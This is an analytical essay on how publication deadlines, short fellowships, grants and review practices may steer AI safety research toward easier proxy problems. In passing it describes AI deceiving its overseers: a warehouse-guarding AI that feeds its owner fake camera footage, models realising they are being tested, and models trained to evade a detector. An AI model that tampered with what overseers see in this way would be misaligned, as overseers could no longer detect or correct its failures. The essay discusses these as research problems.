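# How publication deadlines, short fellowships and career clocks steer AI safety research toward easier problems

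## Target problems, proxy problems and the clocks researchers work to

AI safety research tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, and AI alignment is the part of it that deals with what the systems themselves are trying to do. Many people enter the field through research fellowships of ten or twelve weeks. Others are doctoral students, or academics whose grants last some months, and many write for conferences with fixed submission dates. Critics inside the field say it has drifted towards small problems with quick answers, and these deadlines and short terms are one suspected cause. The opposing view is that deadlines make speculative researchers commit to something others can check.

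### What alignment research is after

In *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, written for people seeking research grants, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) sets out two goals: stopping AI systems from carrying out actions that threaten collective security, even when the systems attempt them, and designing systems that make no such attempt. These problems arise because developers do not write a modern AI model's behaviour line by line. They train it on large amounts of data and reward, then have to infer its aims, if that is the right word, from what it does.

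Most engineering improves by trying something, watching it fail and repairing the fault. Alignment researchers can do this less than they would like. The systems that worry them most, ones that know more than the people overseeing them, may not exist yet, so researchers may have no such failures to study. And a system that was good at deceiving its overseers could pass their tests. Researchers already treat this testing problem as a practical one. Neel Nanda works on interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and mentors fellows at MATS, a nonprofit that runs AI safety fellowships. One of his suggested topics is how to stop models from realising that they are being tested.

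John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, describes a worse version in his essay *The Field of AI Alignment*. His example is eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when its overseers cannot see for themselves. An AI system that guards a warehouse and also controls the cameras could keep burglars out, or it could feed the owner a recording of an undisturbed warehouse. The owner's screen would look the same either way. Wentworth argues that this kind of tampering can, in extreme cases, make a failure undetectable. The researcher then cannot learn from the failure or check a repair, and the developer has no signal to train on.

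Researchers still get some feedback, because they can test and attack current models and study their internals, and those models grow more capable every few months. They disagree about how much of this evidence applies to a system with the ability and the motive to control what researchers see.

### From a target to a proxy

A *target problem* is the problem a researcher ultimately wants solved. A *proxy problem* is a smaller, easier one that the researcher works on instead, hoping that progress on it will carry over to the target.

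One target question is whether a highly capable model would hide its aims from us. Nobody can settle that in a summer, so a fellow who has only a summer might instead ask whether a particular detector finds a planted behaviour in a small model. A planted behaviour is a chosen kind of misbehaviour that researchers deliberately train into a model, such as giving wrong answers about chemistry whenever the question mentions a Tuesday. The detector could be a program that reads the model's internal activity and flags when the planted behaviour is active. This project takes weeks, but the fellow has made five substitutions to reach it, and each drops a difficulty that the target question contains.

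1. **A small model for a highly capable one.** The fellow now assumes that concealment looks much the same at both scales. A more capable model may have ways of hiding things that the small one lacks.
2. **A planted behaviour for one that arose by itself.** The assumption is that both leave similar traces inside the model. Deliberate training on one odd fault may leave a cruder mark, and so an easier one to find.
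3. **One behaviour for an aim.** The Tuesday fault either occurs or does not. An aim can produce many behaviours, including spotless conduct for as long as spotless conduct serves it.
4. **A passive model for one that hides.** The chemistry model does nothing to evade the detector. The target question is about a system that might work against whoever is looking.
5. **A known answer for an unknown one.** The fellow knows that a fault is there and what it is, and can adjust the detector until it fires. Nobody will hold the answer key for the highly capable model.

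With the answer key, the fellow can count hits and misses, improve the detector and report a figure at the end. But the target problem was hard largely because it had no answer key, so the change that lets the fellow finish on time also removes much of the original difficulty.

Researchers can narrow some of the gaps. A colleague could plant the fault and keep it secret. The fellow could train the model to evade the detector and see whether the detector still works, or repeat everything on a larger model. All of this takes time, so a deadline affects the content of the research as well as its pace.

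Researchers also tend to learn more when a method fails on a proxy problem than when it succeeds. If the detector misses a fault that its designer planted in a small, passive model, researchers have little reason to trust it against a capable model that conceals its faults. If it finds the fault, the result carries over to the target problem only if the five assumptions hold. However, failures make weak conference papers, so a fellow near the end of a term has a reason to prefer the success.

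### Step, practice or substitute

Whether the Tuesday project is good research depends on what it is for, and the same experiment can serve quite different purposes.

Some researchers openly choose a proxy as a step toward the target problem. In describing his MATS stream, Nanda starts from what stands between the present and where the field wants to be by the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work), then picks the problems that can be "tractably studied on today's models". Because he states this restriction, critics can argue with it. A fellow who treats the detector as a step would publish a list of the difficulties left out along with the score, and could name the one to restore next. This can be very good research, since much of science advances by studying simplified systems.

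Others choose a proxy problem for practice. In *How to do an excellent AI alignment project*, the course provider AI Safety Fundamentals tells participants in its project sprint that even a few hours a week will take a project far, and that everyone is there to learn. A beginner who builds the Tuesday detector learns how to train a model, run a fair comparison and write up a result. It hardly matters whether the detector would work on a highly capable model, as long as nobody later cites the exercise as evidence that it would.

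The problem begins when a proxy replaces the target without anyone deciding that it should. Wentworth illustrates this with an invented newcomer, Carol, who studies eliciting latent knowledge, reaches the difficulty about tampered sensors, sees no way to begin and reflexively turns to something easier. Any justification comes afterwards. She may say that the problem is impossible without some simplifying assumption, that working on the easier version will make useful marginal progress, or that her work is meant only for near-term AI systems, which will then help with the harder problems. Wentworth thinks that most often she does not consider whether the switch is justified, because the people around her act as if the work were useful.

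Several of Carol's reasons are also good reasons. A researcher taking an honest step would also say, "I am not solving the full problem, but this version should help." Wentworth thinks the details hardly matter because someone who flinches from a hard problem will always find a rationalisation, but this seems to dismiss the reasons too quickly. Even if stated purposes don't distinguish an honest step from a substitute, we can look at whether anyone goes back and restores a dropped difficulty, whether any result would have made the researcher abandon the approach, and whether later papers still mention the five assumptions or only the score.

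The last of these matters because a substitution can happen without someone like Carol. One paper introduces the Tuesday test with every caveat in place. The next uses the test so that its results can be compared with the first paper's, and covers the caveats in one sentence. A few papers later, "detecting deception" means doing well on the test, and the field has changed its question even though each author acted reasonably.

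Wentworth calls this pattern streetlighting, after the joke about the drunk who looks for his keys under the lamp because the light is better there. He believes that most AI safety researchers now search where it is easy to look instead of where the answer is likely to be. His essay is weak evidence for this, since he takes the claim as given, refers readers elsewhere for the argument and admits that he is speculating about what goes on in other people's heads. It is more useful as an explanation of how researchers could come to replace a target problem with an easier one.

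### Clocks and gates

A *clock* is a fixed period by the end of which a researcher must show output. A *gate* is the point at the end of a clock when someone decides, based on that output, whether the researcher continues. Neither term implies wrongdoing, since most people whose work is funded by others work to some clock.

The conference cycle is the fastest clock in machine learning, because the field publishes mainly at conferences. Full papers were due on 6 May 2026 for NeurIPS and 25 September for ICLR, and the ICML deadline is 22 January 2027. If NeurIPS keeps to early May, a major deadline falls every 15 to 20 weeks. NeurIPS sent authors its decisions on 24 September, one day before the ICLR deadline, so a rejected paper could be resubmitted to ICLR almost immediately.

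Fellowships run on a similar timescale. MATS moved to three cohorts a year, and its terms last ten weeks in autumn 2026 and twelve in winter 2027. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at a symposium at the end. Some then receive an *extension* of six or twelve more funded months, which requires a strong project and their mentor's endorsement.

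Grant lengths vary more. UK AISI's alignment fund, *The Alignment Project*, which no longer takes applications, recommended projects of four to six months and considered longer ones case by case (*The Alignment Project Clarification Questions*, 2025). Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, expected projects of six months to two years in a call on AI for high-stakes decisions that ran until February 2026, though that subject is somewhat removed from the technical work on deception.

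The long clocks are in universities. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients* covers the 2,595 people who earned US doctorates in computing in 2024. Their median time to the degree was 5.7 years from entering the doctoral programme and 7.0 years from starting graduate school. These figures exclude people who left before finishing. After the PhD, an academic may spend years on probation before the university grants tenure, a permanent post. The American Association of University Professors' *1940 Statement of Principles on Academic Freedom and Tenure* set the customary American limit on this probation at seven years.

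| Clock | Typical length | What the researcher must show | Who judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference cycle | 15 to 20 weeks between the deadlines of NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML | A complete paper | Volunteer reviewers and the area chairs who oversee them |
| Fellowship term | 10 to 12 weeks at MATS | A research plan midway, a presentation at the end | The mentor and the programme, if the fellow seeks an extension |
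| Extension | 6 or 12 months at MATS | Progress on the project, often a paper | The mentor, then the next employer or funder |
| PhD | Median of 5.7 years in US computing, from the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics | A dissertation, in practice often built from published papers | A committee of academics |
| Grant | 4 to 6 months at UK AISI; 6 months to 2 years at Coefficient Giving | Milestone reports where the funder requires them, then the agreed deliverables | The funder's staff, with expert panels at the application stage |
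| Tenure | At most 7 years under the AAUP principles | A record of research, teaching and service | Senior colleagues, outside referees and university leaders |

The gates differ a lot in severity. A rejected paper sets its author back some months but can be resubmitted. MATS has lately accepted about 80% of the fellows who apply for an extension, and it told applicants for summer 2026 that about 75% of all fellows continue into one. An academic who is denied tenure usually loses the job.

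A time limit can also shape a project before it starts. UK AISI assessed whether applicants could realistically reach their goals within the proposed timeline and budget, and asked for "clear, tangible outputs". The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, a call for research on risks from many interacting AI systems, likewise includes a criterion on whether the milestones are achievable in the stated time. Such criteria give an applicant who wants to study hidden aims a reason to propose the Tuesday detector instead. But AISI also wanted proposals that went beyond incremental improvements to existing work, which creates some pressure in the other direction.

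Once the grant begins, UK AISI pays monthly in arrears, subject to milestone reports, so the grantee has to pass a series of small checks. A doctoral student who takes the median 5.7 years will also see about seventeen major conference deadlines. If a supervisor expects a paper for every second or third of them, the length of the PhD protects the student from short-term pressure less than it appears to. Researchers inside AI companies avoid some of these deadlines but have others, such as the release date of the next model.

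### What is in dispute

Short periods and small problems occur together, but this does not show that the clocks change which problems researchers choose. The fellow with the Tuesday detector might have chosen it even with two years to work, because nobody knows how to begin on the target problem. To show that the clock made the difference, one has to compare the choice with what the same researcher, or a similar one, would have done on a longer clock. It also matters whether researchers change their plans or whether those with slower plans fail at the gates and leave. A count of published papers cannot distinguish these two cases.

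If researchers do shift toward easier problems, the size of the shift matters. Cutting a project from three models to one is a smaller change than giving up on hidden aims as a subject. The ICLR organisers evidently think authors can choose slower work, because their 2027 call asks established researchers for "your slow science" instead of the kind of project they might have submitted five years ago and can now finish in half the time.

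Favouring easier problems may not harm the field. Wentworth thinks the field has gone badly wrong, but he grants that the process he describes could favour easy problems even if they were the right ones to work on. A deadline might help the field if it turned a vague worry about deception into a detector that others could test and break. Judging whether it had helped would require a measure of progress on the target problem itself, and researchers have not agreed on one for hidden aims in highly capable models.

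## How a deadline changes which problems get worked on

A deadline could change which problems a field works on in two ways. A researcher who would have studied hidden aims may build the Tuesday detector instead because they have only ten weeks. This is a *treatment effect*, in which incentives change what a given person chooses to do. Or two researchers may each follow their own interests, one studying hidden aims and the other building detectors, and after ten weeks only the second has a result and an extension. This is a *selection effect*, in which neither researcher has changed their mind, but the field now has one person working on detectors and nobody working on hidden aims.

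In *The Cultural Evolution of Science*, a review of mathematical models of scientific communities, Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino (2022) distinguish deliberate choice from selection. An academic who wants tenure may deliberately pick safe topics. Successful scientists also pass on their habits, for instance by placing many students in good jobs, and this can change a field without anyone changing their practices on purpose. The difference matters for remedies, because encouraging young researchers to take on harder problems may change their choices, but if the selection criteria stay the same, more of them will be evaluated with nothing to show.

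### Alice, Bob and Carol

In his December 2024 essay *The Field of AI Alignment*, Wentworth tells two stories about invented newcomers, one about selection and the other about individual choice.

In an example from Wentworth, Alice and Bob have just finished computer science degrees, and each joins a programme like MATS or gets a short grant. Alice spends a few months on eliciting latent knowledge. She comes to understand much better why the problem is hard, correctly sees that she has no traction on it, and moves to technical governance (technical work that supports AI policy). Bob spends the same months on debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human can judge who is right. He gets some toy results and feels he is making progress, so he continues, and his funders keep supporting him. Wentworth thinks Bob has made no progress on any problem likely to decide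 whether alignment succeeds. Funders can easily see that Bob has produced something, but they can hardly measure whether it helps solve such a problem.

In the main version of the story, Alice leaves by her own judgement. Wentworth also mentions that she might keep trying until she burns out, or that funders might notice her lack of output and stop paying her. He treats all three as selection, but having more time would affect them differently. A two-year grant would keep funders from cutting her off early and might postpone burnout, but it wouldn't change her decision if she had already concluded that she was getting nowhere.

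He adds a special case that involves no deadline. Sam, the head of an AI company, wants to reach AGI first and consults two respected thinkers about a safety strategy. One believes that alignment is very difficult and that racing is incompatible with it. The other's views, read generously, sometimes allow for racing, so Sam adopts as company policy a version that favours racing even more. Wu and colleagues describe a similar mechanism in a model by Bennett Holman and Justin Bruner, where a company funds scientists whose methods already happen to favour its interests. The money makes them more productive, and they pass their methods on to more newcomers.

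Wentworth does not think selection explains everything, because newcomers drift towards easier problems before anyone has judged them. In his example, Carol turns away from the problem of tampered sensors within seconds, and deadlines play no part. She would presumably do the same on a five-year grant, though a ten-week term would make her choice easier to justify. His account of Alice and Bob supports the idea that selection filters out people working on hard problems, but his account of Carol is poor evidence that deadlines change what people choose.

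His remedy has little to do with time either. He blames the practice of recruiting students through university clubs devoted to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. He thinks most of these students lack the background to see any way to start on the hard problems. He would recruit people with roughly the technical knowledge of a physics postdoc, who in his experience often do see one. They would have no reason to avoid the hard problems and would have progress to show.

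Wentworth assumes the drift happens, and Alice and Bob are fictional, so their story doesn't show how strong the effect might be. Some arithmetic helps estimate it.

### A gate with invented numbers

Suppose that 1,000 researchers start on the same day, 500 on a target problem and 500 on a proxy problem. In each ten-week term, a researcher has a 5% chance of a result worth showing on the target problem and an 80% chance on the proxy problem. At the review, researchers with at least one result stay and the rest leave. Nobody switches problems, so the mix changes only because some researchers leave. All the numbers are made up.

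If the chance of a result in one term is *p*, the chance of having nothing after *n* terms is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The share of researchers who pass a gate after *n* terms is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If the gate comes after one term, 25 researchers on the target problem and 400 on the proxy pass, so the share working on the target problem falls from half to about 6%. If the gate comes after five terms, or about a year, 113 target researchers and practically all the proxy researchers pass, and the target share is 18%. With a gate after twenty terms, it is 39%.

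Longer clocks weaken the selection without removing it, and they use a lot of researchers' time. After twenty terms, 179 people have spent nearly four years on the target problem without a result. Repeated gates are also much harsher than a single late one. If the programme holds a gate every ten weeks and requires a new result each time, about one target researcher gets past the second gate, compared with 320 proxy researchers. For these purposes, five years of funding with a decision every ten weeks would be a ten-week clock.

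The table shows how the target share among those who pass depends on the assumptions. Each row changes one assumption and keeps the others.

| Assumption changed | Gate after 1 term | Gate after 5 terms | Gate after 20 terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (5% against 80%) | 6% | 18% | 39% |
| Chance on the target problem rises by 5 points each term, up to 50% | 6% | 36% | 50% |
| Judges also pass 30% of the people with no result | 28% | 31% | 43% |
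| Half of the target researchers have an impossible problem, the rest a 10% chance | 6% | 17% | 31% |
| All target problems are impossible | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Chance on the target problem is 20% from the start | 20% | 40% | 50% |

The case for a long clock is strongest if people get better at a hard problem by working on it. A gate after one year then leaves a target share twice as large as in the basic example, and a gate after four years has no selection effect. The ten-week gate is as harsh as before, because it comes before the experience starts to help. Experience may not help in this way with problems like hidden aims. Alice learned a lot in her few months, but it showed her that she had no workable approach.

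Judges who can recognise a good failed attempt make the most difference when the deadline is short. Alice, for example, might write a careful account of why the obvious approaches to eliciting latent knowledge fail. If judges pass 30% of the people without a result, in both groups, a ten-week gate leaves a larger target share than the one-year gate does in the basic example. But this only works if there are enough places. If the programme has 100 places and the judges rank results above failed attempts, the 425 people with results fill all of them, and the expected target share is back to 6%. When places are limited, credit for failure does little unless judges count it about equally with success.

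In *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science* (2019), Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens found something similar when they simulated laboratories that compete to train successors. When funders gave out money at random or by publication record, publishing negative results reduced false findings only if those results counted for nearly as much as positive ones. When funders picked the most rigorous laboratories, even occasional publication of negative results helped. The simulated laboratories don't choose between hard and easy problems, so the result supports the point only by analogy. Smaldino and colleagues also warn that rigour is hard to assess, and a judge would have the same difficulty telling Alice from someone who did very little for ten weeks.

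If no target problem can be solved, no clock helps, and a gate that moves people to other problems helps the field. The more interesting case is when half of the target researchers have an impossible problem and nobody knows which half. After one term, 475 target researchers have no result, and 250 of them (53%) were working on something impossible, up from 50% at the start. Failing for ten weeks is therefore almost no evidence that a problem is hopeless. After twenty failed terms the figure is 89%. A short gate removes people with next to no information about their problem, and a long one gets that information by letting 250 people fail for four years. Similarly, if Alice is right to give up after a few months, it has to be because of what she understood about the problem, since her lack of results is very weak evidence.

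The last row is close to Wentworth's remedy. Raising the chance from 5% to 20% while keeping the gate at one year protects the target problem about as well as keeping the chance at 5% and moving the gate to four years. If he is right that some people see ways to start on a problem where others see none, recruiting them would achieve more than moderately extending everyone's funding.

### Choosing before the gate

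Under the same numbers, researchers also have a reason to switch to the proxy problem before they start. Someone who benefits only from a result that arrives before a one-term gate would have to value a result on the target problem sixteen times as highly as one on the proxy for the target to be the better choice. With five terms the factor is about 4.4, and with twenty about 1.6. A longer clock therefore weakens the treatment effect along with the selection effect. Gustavo Manso's theory of incentives, which argues for tolerating early failure, addresses this part of the problem. Few researchers calculate like this, and someone seriously worried about deceptive AI may well think that a real result is worth far more than sixteen toy ones.

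Counting the researchers still in the field separates the two effects no better than counting papers does. Suppose 6% of those researchers work on target problems. Perhaps half of everyone who entered the field started on those problems and the gate removed most of them, or perhaps only 6% started on them because the rest had already switched. To find out, one would need to track down the people who left and learn what everyone wanted to work on when they arrived.

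Pass rates put a loose limit on how much a gate can reduce the share of people working on target problems. About 75% of MATS fellows continue into an extension. If fellows had started evenly split between target and proxy problems, this gate could not push the target share below a third, even if everyone who left had been working on a target problem. One such gate could not then cause anything like the fall to 6%. But if only one fellow in ten had started on a target problem, the gate could remove all of them. A high pass rate is also what we would see if most fellows had already picked problems they could finish, so a lenient gate may occur alongside a strong treatment effect.

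### How weak methods spread without cheating

The best-known model of selection in science is about research methods. In *The natural selection of bad science*, Smaldino and McElreath (2016) wanted to explain why statistical power, the chance that a study detects a real effect, stays so low in the social and behavioural sciences. Across 44 reviews of published studies, they found that average power to detect small effects was 0.24, with no sign of improvement over six decades, although methodologists had complained about low power since the 1960s.

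Researchers might cut corners deliberately to help their careers, or they might do their best in a job market that rewards those whose methods happen to produce more papers. Smaldino and McElreath suspect a mix of both, but their simulation models only the second explanation, so nobody in it cheats or responds to incentives. They compare the process to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer without any giraffe having to stretch, because the animals with longer necks got more food and had more offspring.

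The simulation contains 100 labs. Each lab has a power *W* and a level of effort *e*, between 1 and 100, which stands for how carefully it works. In each time step a lab starts a study with probability

1 − 0.2 log₁₀ *e*

so careful labs work more slowly. The chance that a lab wrongly confirms a false hypothesis is

*W* / (1 + (1 − *W*) *e*)

Suppose journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, and one hypothesis in ten is true. With statistical power at 0.8, a careful lab with effort 75 starts a study in about 63% of time steps and wrongly confirms 5% of the false hypotheses it tests. A careless lab with effort 1 starts a study in every time step and wrongly confirms 67%. The careful lab then publishes about 0.08 papers per time step and the careless lab 0.68, between eight and nine times as many. Speed accounts for a factor of 1.6 in that difference,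 and false positives account for the rest. About 36% of the careful lab's papers are false, compared with 88% of the careless lab's.

At the end of each time step in the simulation, the oldest of ten randomly drawn labs closes. The most successful lab in another random ten then founds a new lab, which copies its methods with small changes. Effort fell to its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications and the penalty for a failed replication was a hundred times the original lab's reward for the paper. A few careless labs always avoided being caught and became the most successful.

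*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) reports on a new version of the simulation, which the original pair joined only at a later stage. The new version reproduced the main findings and exposed a coding error in the original. With the error fixed, effort still collapses, but replications temporarily make up almost all research because they are easy to publish.

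Several features of Smaldino and McElreath's argument carry over to AI safety. Honest people can produce the outcome, judges reward what they can see, and successful researchers train the next ones. A mentor whose projects reliably lead to papers can take on new fellows in every cohort, and probably passes on a taste for such projects. In their discussion, Smaldino and McElreath also remark that difficult problems may take years of work before anything is publishable, and that researchers drawn to complex questions may end up without jobs. Their simulation doesn't test this, because all of its hypotheses are equally hard to investigate.

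The main difference is that the careless lab succeeds with papers that are mostly false, while Bob's toy results may be true. Replicating the Tuesday detector would confirm that it finds the Tuesday fault, but would reveal nothing more about hidden aims. The usual remedies for bad science, such as replication and stricter peer review, therefore do little about the choice of problem. The simulated decline also takes many generations of labs, while a gate like the one in the worked example changes the mix of a cohort in ten weeks.

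*The natural selection of good science* (Stewart and Plotkin, 2021) describes a remedy that does seem relevant. In its model, labs can put effort into theory, which lets them choose hypotheses that are more likely to be true. This was enough to restore careful research even without replication. The closest equivalent in the worked example is again to raise the 5%.

### When selection favours risk

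O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, adapted the same framework to the choice between safe and risky research, which makes it much more relevant to AI safety. In her model, half of the 100 labs do safe research, which succeeds 80% of the time and earns one unit of credit. The other half do risky research, which earns more when it succeeds. Each risky lab has its own success rate, always well below 80%, and between a quarter and a half of the risky labs never succeed.

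Safe labs often don't take over. When a risky success earned ten units, risky and safe research won equally often, even though the average risky project was worth only about 0.5 units and a safe one 0.8. In each round only the most successful lab in the sample founds a new one, and the labs at the very top tend to be risk-takers that did well, so the many that did badly make no difference. Harsher competition even made risky research more common. O'Connor points out that treatment and selection can therefore have opposite effects, with fierce competition making individual scientists more cautious while favouring the labs that take risks.

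This does not help the target researchers in the worked example, because O'Connor's labs close only when they are old, even if they have no results. A risky lab can therefore go a long time without results and still collect its large reward. A ten-week gate removes researchers who are still waiting for results, and it gives everyone who passes the same reward, so a breakthrough earns no more than a detector. For target researchers to make up half the field again after such a gate, each of the 25 who succeed would have to bring in sixteen times as many successors as each proxy researcher.

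The successors would also need to be able to repeat the success. When O'Connor dropped the assumption that students inherit their supervisor's success rate, safe research usually won. A student of an economist who models household bargaining can build another such model, but Einstein's students could not be expected to repeat what he did. A fellow can learn to train detectors in one summer, but it is much less clear that someone who had a good idea about hidden aims could teach a fellow to have another.

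O'Connor presents this as an account of what could happen and warns against treating it as firm evidence about competition in real science. She also notes that her model leaves out young researchers who have to publish quickly and on their own to get a job, a pressure that might favour dependable projects. A fellow who hopes for an extension after ten weeks faces much the same pressure.

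## Conference cycles and reviewers' demand for benchmark results

In the invented cohort of 1,000 researchers, the judges at each gate could see at once who had a result. In machine learning, having a result usually means having a paper accepted by a conference, and volunteer reviewers are the first to assess it. Critics say these reviewers favour papers that propose a method, try it on a *benchmark* (a fixed set of test tasks with a score) and show in a table that it scores higher than earlier methods, known as *baselines*. Hidden aims have no agreed benchmark, so if the critics are right, a paper about them is at a disadvantage however good it is.

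### One paper from deadline to resubmission

Suppose the fellow who built the Tuesday detector writes it up for NeurIPS 2026. The first half of the paper compares the new detector with four older ones on three small models, and the new one performs best. For the second half, the fellow trained the models to evade the detector. It still catches some of them, and the fellow does not yet know why it misses the others. These evasion experiments are messier but closer to the target problem, because they restore one of the difficulties that the project had dropped.

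Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning who then sat on the ICLR board and advised NeurIPS, wrote in *Time to rethink the publication process in machine learning* (2020) that his group faced a deadline roughly every two months, since it also published at conferences on computer vision and language processing. Students sometimes came to him two months before a deadline and asked for an idea they could finish in time. This is a plain example of a treatment effect, since the student starts from the time available and looks for a problem that fits. But it is an anecdote, and we don't know what those students would have worked on otherwise.

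Deadlines also affect how labs use their computers. Gil and Jha (2024), in *Final Report of the 2024 NSF Workshop on Envisioning National Resources*, summarise a workshop funded by the US National Science Foundation to plan shared computing for AI research. Participants described a tempo of "deadline after deadline", with labs running experiments continuously to have enough findings for each one. Some groups that share machines have agreed to set priorities by the conference calendar. Researchers who want time on national machines have to say in advance what they will do and what results they expect, which participants thought might put exploratory work at a disadvantage.

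The fellow's comparison table covers five detectors on three models, so it has fifteen entries, and the fellow can work out in April how many will be finished in time. The evasion experiments can't be planned this way because each puzzling result leads to another experiment, so with two weeks left, the fellow sensibly finishes the table.

The paper then has to fit the page limit. The NeurIPS *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows nine pages of main text, including figures and tables. Authors can add appendices, but reviewers do not have to read them. Fifteen numbers take up a quarter of a page. For the evasion experiments, describing how the models learned to evade the detector, which ones succeeded and what might explain it could take three pages, so the fellow moves most of the description to an appendix and keeps one paragraph in the main text.

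Reviewers then give the paper an overall score from 1 to 6. Technically solid papers on the borderline get a 3 or a 4, and the organisers give "limited evaluation" as an example of a reason to choose the 3. A 6 requires an exceptionally strong evaluation. The evasion experiments are an evaluation too, and probably more informative than the benchmark results. But a reviewer with several papers to read can spot a missing row in a table in a minute, whereas judging whether the fellow trained the evasive models sensibly takes time and knowledge of the subject. The rules also give reviewers grounds to ask for another row. Authors need not outperform methods that appeared after 1 March, but a rival detector from late February counts as earlier work, and the fellow had only about ten weeks to find and run it.

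Next, the authors respond to the reviews, with up to 10,000 characters for each. They may report new results but cannot upload a revised paper, and the reviewers' recommendations should rest on the original submission. In 2026 the organisers also piloted a first assessment, written by area chairs before the authors respond (*Refining the Review Cycle*, 2026). The chairs should list the questions that could change the decision, such as one about a missing critical baseline, and steer authors away from unreasonable requests for more experiments. If the concerns are valid and too large to address in a rebuttal, the chairs encourage the authors to revise the work and submit it elsewhere.

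Suppose one reviewer wants a comparison with the February detector, and another asks what the Tuesday fault has to do with a model that has aims of its own. The fellow can answer the first reviewer within days by adding three numbers to a table. The second reviewer's question is better, but no experiment that fits into the response period could settle it, so the fellow can only admit the limitation. That may be enough, since NeurIPS asks reviewers to reward authors for being open about limitations, but a missing comparison is still less of a risk to the paper.

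NeurIPS accepted 24.5% of main-track submissions in 2025, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs* (2025). If the fellow's paper is rejected, the ICLR deadline is the day after the decision. The fellow may have been preparing to resubmit since the reviews arrived, and the quickest way to prepare is to add the benchmark results that reviewers asked for. The next reviewers are not supposed to look for the old reviews. Bengio describes researchers who resubmit, get new reviewers and are eventually accepted because the process is noisy.

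There is some evidence that conference reviewing is noisy. *Ideas for Improving the Field of Machine Learning* (Sodhani, Jaiswal and colleagues, 2020), a report on discussions at a NeurIPS 2019 workshop, cites an experiment at the 2014 conference that led to an estimate that a second round of reviewing would have rejected most of the accepted papers (95% confidence interval 40% to 75%).

Noise in reviewing helps an unusual paper if its author can wait. Suppose the paper with the table has a 35% chance at each conference, a paper with only the evasion experiments has a 10% chance, and attempts are independent. (These numbers are invented too, and real attempts are not independent, since a paper keeps its faults.) The first paper is 3.5 times as likely to get in at the first attempt, but only 2.7 times as likely to get in within three attempts (73% against 27%). On average, though, the first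 paper needs about three attempts, which is a year of conferences, and the second needs ten, which is more than three years. A doctoral student might be able to wait that long, but a fellow cannot.

No reviewer in this story objects to the evasion experiments, but at every step the fellow has a reason to work on the table first. The story shows only what the published rules make possible. Evidence of how often this happens comes mostly from counts of papers and insiders' impressions.

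### More papers, and more to review

Chen, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!*, report that the publication rate per author in AI more than doubled in a decade, to over 4.5 papers a year. They took publication counts for 2015 to 2024 from CSRankings, a public database of computer science professors and their conference papers. For each field they then calculated

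papers per head = papers published / effective faculty

where a professor who works in *n* fields counts as 1/*n* of a person in each. The 4.5 is therefore a figure per professor, although the abstract speaks of authors.

Professors put their names on the work of a whole group. If a professor has five students and publishes 4.5 papers a year, each student leads slightly less than one paper a year on average, far fewer than one for every deadline. If the typical group doubled in size over the decade, the number of papers per professor would double without any student working faster or choosing a smaller problem. Output per professor stayed fairly stable in other areas of computer science, at less than half the AI level, so something did change in AI, but the data do not show how much of the change came from larger groups and how much from faster or smaller projects.

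Chen and colleagues also argue that the pressure discourages risky, long-term research. Their evidence on mood comes from 405 Reddit threads about conferences, and an automatic test classed 71% of them as negative. People who post about conferences are evidently unhappy, but this is very weak evidence about which problems they choose.

The growing load on reviewers is easier to document. NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. In *Three Machine Learning Publication Venues for the Research Agent Era*, Raffel (2026) gives his own unofficial figure of around 40,000 for 2026. CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, received 16,092 submissions in 2026, 24% more than the year before, according to the Computer Vision Foundation's *CVPR 2026 Fields 16,000+ Paper Submissions on Technical Advances in AI* (2026).

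Colin Raffel, a machine learning researcher, thinks AI tools account for part of the rise. In his trials, a coding agent given a few example papers and an outline of the research process could produce a plausible workshop-quality submission after a few hours of computing. Such an agent seems well suited to a project like the fellow's fifteen-entry table. A good table would then be weaker evidence of effort or skill than it used to be, and reviewers might value harder work more. They might also receive so many competent tables that they have less time for anything unusual.

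Some journals review papers on a rolling schedule, with no common deadline. NeurIPS will present 88 papers from these journals at its December 2026 meeting, compared with the thousands of papers in a typical main track.

### Do reviewers demand benchmark gains?

Reviewers might overlook weak arguments when a paper has strong benchmark results, or they might reject a well-argued paper because its results are weak or missing. Only the second would directly harm a researcher who has a good idea about hidden aims in AI models but no results to report.

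In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) criticise four habits in machine learning papers, including presenting speculation as explanation and failing to show which part of a method produced the gain. In a section that they label as speculation, they suggest that rapid progress has bred an attitude in which strong results excuse weak arguments. Reviewers see a paper once. If they reject it for a poor explanation, it may go unchanged to the next conference, where nobody may notice the flaw, so they may decide that it is best to accept it. By this reasoning, frequent conferences make each review weaker, because a rejection delays publication by only a few months.

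The same section comes closer to the second complaint when it discusses experienced reviewers with too many papers to review. Lipton and Steinhardt suspect that these reviewers fall back on a checklist, which rewards formulaic papers over more ambitious ones that do not fit the template. They collected no data on reviewers, and submissions have grown greatly since 2018. Sodhani and colleagues make the second complaint directly, describing a culture of "crushing the benchmark" in which a paper must be both novel and better than everything before it. This too is the view of people who had come to a workshop to discuss what was wrong with the field.

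The current rules are quite different. NeurIPS asks reviewers of ordinary papers whether theory or experiments support the claims, and counts new insight into existing methods as a form of originality. For 2026 it also had authors declare a contribution type, which changes how reviewers should apply the criteria. One of the five types is for practical applications, and the table shows what the other four would mean for work on hidden aims.

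| Type at NeurIPS 2026 | What authors can leave out | What reviewers still expect | A possible safety paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Nothing in particular | Well-supported claims and a complete piece of work | The Tuesday detector and its table |
| Theory | Experiments | Sound proofs and suitable assumptions | A proof that detectors of a certain kind must miss some evasive models |
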